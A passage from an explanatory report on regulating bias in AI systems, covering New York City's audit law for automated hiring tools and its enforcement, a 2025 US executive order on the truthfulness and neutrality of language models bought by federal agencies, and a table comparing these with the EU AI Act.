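The ratio is calculated without the training data or the applicants' real abilities, so it would be the same if the women were just as good at the job as the men and the tool was wrong about them. In *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, a collection of responses to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, one commenter objected that such an audit equates bias with differences between groups. That criticism is fair if the ratio is taken as proof that a tool is biased, but the ratio has an advantage as a warning, because historical bias shows up in it even when every prediction is accurate.

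DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers must publish the results, including the ratio, but that the law doesn't require any particular action in response, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Employers and employment agencies, not the company that sells the tool, are responsible for the audit.

The city has enforced the law since July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that state auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because of how the department handled complaints. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

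In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It takes the facts as its standard, requiring models to be truthful and to prioritise historical accuracy when users ask for factual information. One of its reasons is that a model, apparently Gemini, changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders.

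The order also requires neutrality, which it defines partly by what developers intended. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order's main example of an ideology is "diversity, equity and inclusion", so it reflects a position on which departures from neutrality matter most.

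It is hard for outsiders to tell what a model's developers intended. OLMo 3 wrote about more women after post-training than before, but nobody has shown that its developers wanted this, and nobody could tell from the stories alone. If the hiring tool were a language model in federal use, it would probably satisfy the order's truthfulness requirement, because its predictions are accurate and the order contains no test for the injustice behind them.

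Agencies must put these requirements into their contracts, and the companies that sell them models must comply. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

| Rule | Required comparison | Who must act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Data with the people on whom the system will be used, plus a check for harmful or illegal bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Adopted, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
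| New York City's Local Law 144 | Each group's selection rate with the highest group's | Employers and employment agencies | In force, with weak enforcement so far |
| US order on federal purchasing | Factual answers with the facts, and the developers' choices with a standard of neutrality | Federal agencies and their suppliers | In effect, with guidance for agencies since December 2025 |
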